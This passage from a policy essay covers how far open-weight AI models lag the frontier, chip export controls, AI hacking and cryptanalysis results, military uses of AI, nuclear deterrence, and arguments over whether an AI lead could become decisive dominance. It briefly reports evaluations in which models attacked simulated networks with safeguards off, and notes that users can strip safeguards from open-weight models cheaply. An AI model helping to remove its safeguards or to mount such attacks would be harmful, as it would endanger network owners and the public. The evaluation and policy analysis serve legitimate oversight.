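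Mozilla also estimates that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that the gap has recently widened. A small error in either growth rate would also change the catch-up date substantially.

Government evaluators have found larger gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own test results implied about two. The evaluators gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

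odds of success = e^(θ − δ)

The scores are the ones that best fit the results on all the tasks. On the published scale, each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93 percent of the time.

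*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, looked only at hacking. It found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

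| Estimate | Follower | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general ability | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | best open-weight models | general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | best open-weight models | length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields, with some private tests | 8 months |
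| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because developers can see some tests in advance. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train on material close to the public tests, or the private tests may cover skills that followers find harder to copy. Either way, a buyer with an unfamiliar problem should expect performance closer to the private results.

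The size of a gap also depends on which skill is measured. On 17 July 2026 the news site Axios covered Moonshot's Kimi K3 under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later the British and American evaluators' joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the model well below the best American models at hacking. Raschka's method puts it 95 days behind. All three can be right, because a model can write code almost as well as the leader and still be much worse at breaking into a network.

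Analysts working from the same scores still have to decide which models to compare. A follower's score usually falls between those of two older closed models. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that measuring the lag from the better of those two models understates it, while measuring from the worse one overstates it. Fitting a smooth trend to each side's scores avoids the choice but hides sudden jumps. The tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every test belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set can't fairly compare models several years apart.

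None of these estimates includes models that developers have kept private. If an American company has a private model three months ahead of its public ones, a follower 93 days behind the public frontier is about six months behind the private model. For trade, the public gap may matter more, since customers can't buy a private model. A government worried about a rival's military or research use would want to know the gap with private models included.

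### How AI knowledge spreads

Followers learn most easily from published research, but just knowing that something works can also help. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. DeepSeek matched it with R1 in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count. DeepSeek published its own method along with the weights, so other developers no longer had to work it out.

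A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. The committees want tougher measures against Chinese models, so they have a reason to play down Chinese skill. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also published useful methods of their own, which they could not have learned from a chatbot's answers.

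Distillation might help explain why the followers do worse on private tests. A model trained on the leader's answers to common questions may not learn how to handle a long, unfamiliar task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which covers the joint assessment, suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is a guess, because outsiders can't see what Moonshot trained the model on. If it is right, a company that depends on distillation can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to overtake it.

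Thieves can take what developers don't publish. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. A model's weights are a more compact target, since a trillion parameters at one byte each fit on a portable drive. A thief who took them would have a working copy of the model, though not necessarily the knowledge to train the next one.

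That knowledge is mostly in people's heads, and followers can hire those people, as Japan did. In 2025 Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and joined the Chinese company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Unlike the foreigners Japan hired, many of the researchers who make this move are going home. China also trains so many researchers of its own that it needs outsiders less than Japan did in the 1870s.

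### Chip controls

Chips are harder to move than ideas, and the United States has tried to restrict China's supply since October 2022. It loosened some of its rules in January 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips bound for China and began deciding case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition in the Federal Register is that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers.

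The rules tightened again on 19 November 2026. A summary by a law firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes four main changes:

- **Rented computing.** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.
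- **Third countries.** Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt.
- **Chip factories.** Companies that make, package or test advanced chips for designers without US approval must presume that these are restricted data-centre chips. The rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.
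- **Model weights.** BIS formally withdrew most of a January 2025 rule that it had already stopped enforcing, including a control on the export of some models' weights.

The limit for rented computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach that limit. The largest American training clusters have more than 100,000 chips, so the rule would stop a Chinese company from renting a cluster close to that size without a licence, while still letting small customers rent without one.

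The Brussels Act let traders sell flintlocks but not rifles, much as the American rules restrict only chips above a performance threshold. Both also had to deal with trade through third countries, with guns passing through Djibouti and Muscat and chips through Malaysia and Singapore. However, the United States has far more influence over Malaysia and Singapore than Britain had over Djibouti, which was a French port.

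Chips have still been smuggled into China on a large scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the smuggled Nvidia chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips. According to the same summary, Chinese developers are likely to respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them in foreign data centres. The rule is too new to have affected any of the measured lags.

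AI chips have few possible sellers, which gives the United States an advantage that no party to the Brussels Act had. Gunmakers in Belgium, Britain, France and Germany competed to sell similar rifles, but Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. China is responding by making its own AI chips, which Huawei already sells, so the United States and its allies also restrict the sale of chipmaking machines.

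### Holding back a model

A developer can also keep a model to itself or choose who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before others could exploit them. These were eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

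All eleven named partners are based in the United States. The British government also had early access through its AI Security Institute, which tested the model that month. Software from Apple and Microsoft runs all over the world, so the repairs gave other countries some protection. But banks and power companies in those countries could not use the model to check their own systems unless Anthropic gave them access. A private company, rather than a treaty or an export licence, determined which countries would get the new capability first.

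Anthropic's restriction did not last long. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The congressional committees report that in September, five months after Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to it at building complete cyberattacks. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee estimates costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

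The restriction was meant to give defenders time, and it gave them five months. It quickly failed to keep the technology from rivals, partly because Chinese companies had reasons to give their models away. The Chinese government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and customers who build on Chinese models may later pay for related services. France armed Menelik for a comparable reason, since it gained from weakening its rivals' control. The supply of Chinese models could also stop, since Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the committees.

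### Does software spread faster than rifles?

France adopted the Gras rifle in 1874, and Samori's smiths were copying it roughly fifteen years later. Today's best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the leading models on most estimates, so AI spreads dozens of times faster in calendar time. A copy of a model is also perfect and costs almost nothing, whereas each of Samori's rifles took days of skilled work.

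The difference is much smaller when measured in generations of the technology. France had replaced the Gras with the Lebel, a magazine rifle with smokeless powder, in 1886, so Samori was about one generation behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 when the best closed model was Fable 5.2, so it was also one generation behind. Followers in AI copy faster, but the technology also changes faster. For a state planning a war, calendar time matters more than generations. Training troops and building weapons around a new model still takes years, so a lead of a few months may end before an army can use it.

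A downloaded model also becomes outdated quickly. Suppose a country downloads the best open-weight model today and doesn't replace it for a year. If Mozilla's estimates hold, the leader's newest model would by then handle tasks about eight times as long as the downloaded model could. The country would still have its model, so it would be better off than Menelik was when he ran out of cartridges. But it would depend on others for new models, as Ethiopia did for aircraft in 1935.

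A model also needs chips every time someone uses it, much as a rifle needs ammunition. A government could copy the best open-weight model in an afternoon and still have too few chips to run it for its whole army or civil service. Models therefore spread faster than rifles to countries with data centres, but countries without them may have little access except by renting it.

### Does compute play the part of Japan's factories?

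Training and testing new models takes far more compute than running one copy, so in that respect data centres resemble Japan's arsenals. A country without large data centres can use and adapt other people's models but can't do much to advance the frontier. The comparison also supports the American decision to control chips more tightly than weights, since a follower that gets only the finished product depends on others for the next one.

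China's record makes compute look less decisive. It has acquired about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022, yet its best models are only months behind. Copying takes fewer resources than inventing, and Chinese developers have many skilled researchers who have learned to work with less compute. If the leaders stop distillation and close the market for rented chips, the lag should grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. A much larger increase would be good evidence that China had been relying on American models and chips, whereas a steady lag would suggest that its developers can now advance largely on their own.

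A data centre full of imported chips is also a weaker asset than a steelworks, because it can't make its own replacements, whereas Japan could use its steel to build more factories. World computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, so if a country could buy no more chips, its share would halve in that time. The closer equivalent of Japan's heavy industry is a chip factory, along with the firms that make its machines and materials. China is trying to build all of this under restrictions that Meiji Japan never faced. Britain was glad to sell Japan battleships, and Japan still needed about forty years to build one of its own.

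Most other countries have neither the chip factories nor the data centres. Some, such as the United Arab Emirates, are buying data centres, which puts them closer to Muhammad Ali's Egypt, with its imported machinery, than to Japan. Whether they do better than Egypt did will depend on how many of their own engineers learn to train models and on whether the United States keeps selling them chips.

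## What frontier AI adds to military power, and what nuclear weapons still prevent

Steamboats and quinine helped European armies because each removed a particular obstacle to conquest. Data centres and trained engineers don't by themselves let one state coerce another, but frontier AI might remove several obstacles to doing so, including guarded computer networks, secret codes, slow planning and a public's unwillingness to lose soldiers. So far the evidence is strongest for networks and codes.

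### Breaking into networks

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by letting them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. The institute then built harder networks, and two OpenAI models have now beaten the hardest of them without human help, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

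The builders of the Zero Energy network had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one the institute did not know about. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists conditions that made the attack easier. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A security team might have noticed the models and shut them out. The lack of safeguards matters less for a contest between states, because a government on good terms with the developer could probably get a model without them.

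The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The median run cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts at that price. Skilled human hackers are scarce, so intelligence agencies have had to choose their targets carefully. With models like these, an agency could try to break into thousands of networks at once and see which attempts succeed.

The tests also suggest that a short lead can matter a great deal. A country whose best model was GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed to break into this network, while a rival one generation ahead would have succeeded every time. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the frontier, which could be long enough for a similar gap to appear.

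Attacks outside the laboratory have so far depended less on the best models. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The centre found that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and that attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These attacks show what happens as AI spreads, but they are little evidence of what a leading state could do with a model nobody else has.

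Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders. He cites a security researcher's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker just needs a method that works, but a hospital has to decide who may take its systems offline to repair them. Defenders also benefit. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. A poor country running old software may never install such fixes, so AI could widen the gap between states even when the fixes are free.

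Breaking into a network does not by itself force a government to make concessions. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, and Ukraine conceded nothing. Hacking has mostly been more useful for spying or for helping an army that is already attacking. An attack on thousands of essential systems at once could be far more damaging, but no state has tried one.

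### Breaking codes

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected codes or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

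Anthropic had already published less serious results in July. Its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

The December findings differ because they concern codes that people use now. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose, so for a time two American companies and their government knew about flaws in codes that other countries relied on. An intelligence agency with that knowledge might be able to read messages it had recorded years earlier.

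Outsiders can't tell how practical such an attack would be. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said in a notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*. Both statements could be right if the attack takes too many resources to use on ordinary people but is worth using on a few valuable targets.

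The American government urged everyone to change codes, which gives up part of its advantage. It had good reason to, since its own networks use the same codes and a rival might find the same flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish replacing their own codes in the first half of 2027, and many governments will take much longer. If Chinese developers are less than a year behind, they could find the flaws while much of the world is still exposed, and the United States would have had sole use of them for only a few months.

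### Intelligence and planning

In his February 2026 statement refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans, Dario Amodei said the US government was already using Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but did not say what they had used it for. In March the *Washington Post* reported that Maven, a military system with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets for American strikes on Iran and ranked them by importance.

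These reports rely on anonymous sources, and they show that the armed forces use frontier models but not how much difference the models make. The United States had overwhelming military superiority over Venezuela and Iran before it began using Claude. Ranking targets faster lets an air force strike more of them in the first days of a war, which is useful if the target list is accurate.

Pruet and colleagues describe how better planning could give one side a sudden advantage. They define a planner's planning horizon as the number of decisions ahead it can reliably evaluate. Some moves are traps that look good at first but turn out badly several decisions later. If the trouble appears at the eighth decision, a planner with a horizon of six or seven will fall into the trap. One with a horizon of eight will avoid it and can set the same trap for an enemy. More computing power might therefore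 bring no visible benefit for some time and then a large one.

The idea works best in a game like chess, where both players can see the board. In war, planners are unsure where the enemy is and what he will do. A model that predicts each step correctly 90 percent of the time will get eight steps in a row right only 43 percent of the time.

AI could also make secrets harder to keep. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, told Pruet and colleagues that patterns in how American forces operate could help enemies find those forces. A model might also rediscover technical secrets. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but other researchers worked it out independently.

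### Weapons research and autonomous forces

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues considered it an open question whether AI could make surprising discoveries of its own. The cryptographic results have since settled that question for at least one branch of mathematics with military uses. Physical weapons are harder to advance, because someone has to build and test them. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, and two sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that better predictions from a wrong theory could keep scientists using it for longer. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier model has sped up the development of a major weapon.

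Autonomous forces could reduce deaths among an invader's own people, much as quinine did for Europeans in West Africa. Some experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that leaders would come to see war as riskless. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects billions of drones. Ukraine's cheap drones already steer themselves to a target in some cases, but they run small specialised models. In February, Amodei refused to let the Defense Department use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, saying that frontier models were not reliable enough. An army of machines that could take and hold a city is still a projection.

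### How quickly armed forces can use it

Richard Danzig thinks the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compares an army that can't absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another expert told Pruet and colleagues that officials have plenty of information about AI but don't yet believe it in their gut. Factory owners had a similar problem with electricity. They first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little until they rearranged the work.

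Spending supports Danzig's view. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if it had spent all $800 million in one year, that would have been less than 1 percent of the roughly $140 billion it planned to spend on research, development and testing.

The reported uses of Claude suggest that some adoption is faster. Anthropic and the software company Palantir began offering Claude to American defence agencies in November 2024, and about fourteen months later it was helping to plan military operations. That delay is still longer than most estimates of how far China's models lag behind America's. A country whose models were six months behind, but which put them to use a year faster, would have equally capable AI in military use six months sooner.

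Former officials have seen many military projects run late, so they may expect the same of AI. OpenAI also sells to governments and would benefit if they adopted AI faster. But even an army that adopts AI quickly needs enough missiles to hit the targets it finds.

### What it would take to disarm a nuclear state

Neither the Khalifa nor Samori Touré could have destroyed London or Paris in response to an invasion. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, including China, Russia and the United States. If the state leading in AI wanted to conquer another nuclear-armed state, it would first have to prevent that state from retaliating. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once for this to happen.

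Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, and the United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on this. Ten days after leaving port, a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 15 million square kilometres of open ocean. Covering that area takes about 190,000 sensors if each can detect a submarine from 5 kilometres away, but only about 1,900 if the range is 50 kilometres.

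A much more sensitive detector could therefore change a great deal. The magnetic disturbance from a submarine's steel hull weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away takes about a thousand times the sensitivity. Pruet and colleagues report that researchers are using AI to separate such signals from background noise and to look for superconductors that would make more sensitive detectors practical. No breakthrough had been confirmed by February 2026. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues also imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which would bring a century's progress by 2040. The US Navy plans to use its new Columbia-class submarines for decades after that, so the scenario shows why a navy can't wait for proof before it starts to adapt.

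Missile launchers on trucks are easier to see but can move, hide in tunnels and travel among decoys. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile launchers for weeks without confirming that they had destroyed any. Satellites are far better now and AI can search their pictures quickly, but an attacker has to locate nearly every launcher at the same moment, and the launchers need to move only a few kilometres to escape.

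The attacker would then need to shoot down whatever survived. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner as expecting robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. A rival that saw those factories going up could build more missiles and decoys, or switch to cruise missiles that fly too low for the interceptors to hit.

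Nuclear states have prepared for an attack that cuts their leaders off from their weapons, which might seem the easier approach given what models can now do to a company network. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as the "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states will be tempted to copy it, which would protect their deterrent but create more ways to start a war by accident.

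Some simple arithmetic shows how well all this would have to work. Suppose the target has N warheads. The attacker destroys each one before launch with probability d, and shoots down each survivor with probability s. If the outcomes are independent, then:

chance that nothing gets through = [1 − (1 − d) × (1 − s)]^N

North Korea has about 50 warheads and China had about 600 in early 2025, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

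| Destroyed before launch | Survivors shot down | Nothing gets through: 50 warheads | Nothing gets through: 600 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 50 percent | 8 percent | almost never |
| 95 percent | 80 percent | 61 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent | 55 percent |

Even in the last row, a state that attacked China would have close to a 50 percent chance of escaping unharmed. To raise that chance to 90 percent, it could let through no more than about one warhead in 5,700. A small arsenal is much more vulnerable. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so a rival that could follow that boat would be close to being able to disarm Britain.

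In practice the outcomes would be correlated, because one submarine can carry dozens of warheads and a sensor that found one submarine would probably find others. The result is therefore more likely to be all or nothing than the table suggests. The attacker would also have only one try and could not rehearse against the real target, whereas European armies lost men on failed expeditions, learned from them and came back.

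### Aschenbrenner and his critics

Aschenbrenner argues that AI will take over AI research, then compress decades of military progress into a few years. He says the leader's advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", because the leader could find submarines and launchers, stop missiles and overwhelm the enemy with drones. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. They also quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which compares the power of a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors' power over the Aztecs. But Cortés took Tenochtitlan with the help of more than 75,000 local allies after a smallpox epidemic, and the Aztecs had no way of striking Spain.

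The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear state. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat the methods for doing so, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani took a similar position in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and Patell and Guest cite them on how difficult the technical conditions would be to meet. The defender has the easier job because only a few of its weapons need to survive. It can also use AI to design better decoys and quieter submarines, even if its models are some months old.

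Rendall and colleagues suggest that guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. If so, Fearon can't be sure that countermeasures would work, but Aschenbrenner has no better grounds for saying they would fail. Fearon has the stronger case for today's AI and for what a modest extension of present trends would produce. Finding every submarine and building thousands of interceptors would take years of physical work that a rival could see and respond to. A rival that merely feared a disarming strike might still put its missiles on hair-trigger alert.

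Nuclear weapons also do not protect everything a state cares about; they mainly prevent conquest. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, because it rightly expected Britain not to use them over the islands. A state that leads in AI could hack a nuclear state's companies, read its messages or cut off its chip supply without much risk of nuclear retaliation.

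### States without nuclear weapons

More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, and the colonial comparison fits them much better. After the January raid, Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the Venezuelan government and cooperated with Washington over oil under the threat of further attack. This resembles informal empire by Headrick's test, because the United States used force and then threats to get what it wanted from a government it did not replace. It probably did not need frontier AI, since stealth aircraft, special forces and good intelligence had given it that ability for years.

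Iran shows how much a larger state can resist. American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader on the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, but the war went on for weeks. Iran fired missiles and drones at its neighbours and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strikes, however well targeted, did not produce a government that would do what Washington wanted. Pizarro had more success after capturing Atahualpa because the emperor was alive and his subjects kept obeying him.

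AI could make such campaigns easier by finding targets faster, disabling air defences by attacking their networks and putting fewer soldiers at risk. A government might then start wars it would once have thought too difficult or expensive, as Britain did in Sudan when it had a railway and Egyptian money. Occupying the country afterwards would still require people willing to work for the occupier.

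North Korea's case suggests that nuclear weapons can protect even a state with very backward technology. It is decades behind the United States in most fields, but the United States has not attacked it since it tested its first bomb in 2006. The bomb may not be the whole reason, because the United States had not attacked it in the half century before the test either. North Korea also has an alliance with China and thousands of artillery guns within range of greater Seoul.

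### Sovereignty and alliances

In the 1890s European governments regarded conquest as a lawful way to acquire territory. The United Nations Charter forbade it in 1945, and states have rarely annexed a whole neighbour since. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of more than thirty countries drove it out within seven months. The rule is weaker against powerful states. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s in return for promises to respect its borders. The rule also does little to stop informal control, which leaves borders unchanged.

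Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could promise to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. They doubt that the promise would be enough on its own. A government that breaks its word loses some of its reputation, but it might consider that loss small compared with the benefit of lasting supremacy.

About thirty countries without nuclear weapons, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, rely on American ones through alliances. These alliances make them much safer from China or Russia than Samori's state was from France, but don't protect them from the United States, which also leads in AI. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries to make Denmark give up Greenland. He withdrew the threat within days, after European governments had talked of retaliating and share prices had fallen. Denmark's other allies helped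 it with trade and diplomacy, which succeeded against an American government that still wanted European markets.

Countries that stop trusting the American guarantee may want nuclear weapons of their own. Japan already has the plutonium and the engineers, and most South Koreans regularly say in polls that they favour building a bomb. A new nuclear state would start with a small arsenal, and better sensors would threaten small arsenals first.

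## When a lead becomes lasting dominance

Finding every enemy submarine or building thousands of interceptors would take a leading state years, but most estimates put the best open-weight models only three to eight months behind the frontier. A lead that short would decide little unless progress became much faster or the leader could stop others from catching up. In trying to work out when a lead would last, Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned from military history, Tom Davidson from the mathematics of economic growth, and Tobias Sytsma from 4,000 computer simulations.

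### A 30-year lead in the industrial era

Steam power spread gradually among several rival states, and none of them took over the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single AI project might be able to do so even if AI also spread gradually. He started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument runs as follows:

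1. At several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. A 30-year lead over everyone else would therefore have been decisive in the industrial era.
3. If progress becomes 10 times faster, three years will bring as much change as 30 used to. If it becomes 100 times faster, 0.3 years will be enough, which is less than four months.
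4. An AI project could plausibly build up a lead of that length.

Kokotajlo put the chance that a project would gain this power at 30 percent or more. For the first step he borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He also noted that iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

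Colonial history supports the part of this argument about battles. The *Nemesis* destroyed Chinese forts and war junks with very few losses. But the United States was far more than 30 years ahead of the Taliban in military technology, and it still lost Afghanistan in 2021. No industrial state ever had a 30-year lead over all the others, so Kokotajlo has to rely on imaginary wars for the rest of the argument.

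A four-month lead would also leave little time to act. Kitchener's army took two and a half years to reach Omdurman, partly because it had to build a railway. Machines might build faster than his labourers, but the leading state's generals and politicians would still need time to decide what to do.

### Hoarded ideas and leaks

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that one project could pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, projects discover ideas and either share them or keep them secret. Each project can use its own secrets and every shared idea.

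Suppose ten projects keep their discoveries to themselves. Nine of them find 10 ideas a year each, and the leader finds 12. After five years, the leader has 60 ideas to use and each rival has 50. The leader is ahead of every rival, even though the nine have found 450 ideas between them.

This lead depends on secrecy. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only a little more common even if research became 10 or 100 times faster, because people would still run the companies and governments involved. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed another four years to make its first bomb.

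Britain had little success keeping its industrial secrets. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America anyway in 1789 and rebuilt the machines from memory. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would leak less than Britain's whole economy did. That's plausible for a project that sells nothing, but today's leading companies sell access to their models, and rivals can train on those models' answers.

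### Why Kokotajlo withdrew the argument

A few months later Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in ideas, meaning the number that the leader has and the follower lacks, with a clock-time lead, measured in months or years. When everyone speeds up, the follower catches up on the same number of ideas in less time.

He illustrated the mistake with a leader that makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 percent from ideas available to everyone. The numbers below follow his example, with a follower that makes slightly fewer discoveries of its own.

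| | Before the speed-up | One year after a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas available to everyone, per year | 90 | 900 |
| Leader's own secret discoveries, per year | 10 | 100 |
| Follower's own secret discoveries, per year | 9 | 90 |
| Leader's advantage in ideas | 100 | 110 |
| Time the follower needs to catch up | about 1 year | about 6 weeks |

The leader is now 110 ideas ahead of the follower, ten more than before, but its lead in time has almost disappeared. At the old rate of 100 ideas a year, 3,000 ideas took 30 years. The leader can now find or pick up that many in three years, as Kokotajlo had said, but so can the follower. The speed-up has therefore hardly brought the leader closer to dominance.

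If nobody shares anything, however, the gap in progress can grow even when the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows. If progress sped up tenfold, a follower still one year behind would lack what used to be ten years of progress.

Kokotajlo gave up his explanation of how the leader would keep its lead, but he still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during such a speed-up. He suggested that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start might still pull far enough ahead. Christiano, whose forecast he had used, found this more plausible for a major country than for a company.

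### Outgrowing the rest of the world

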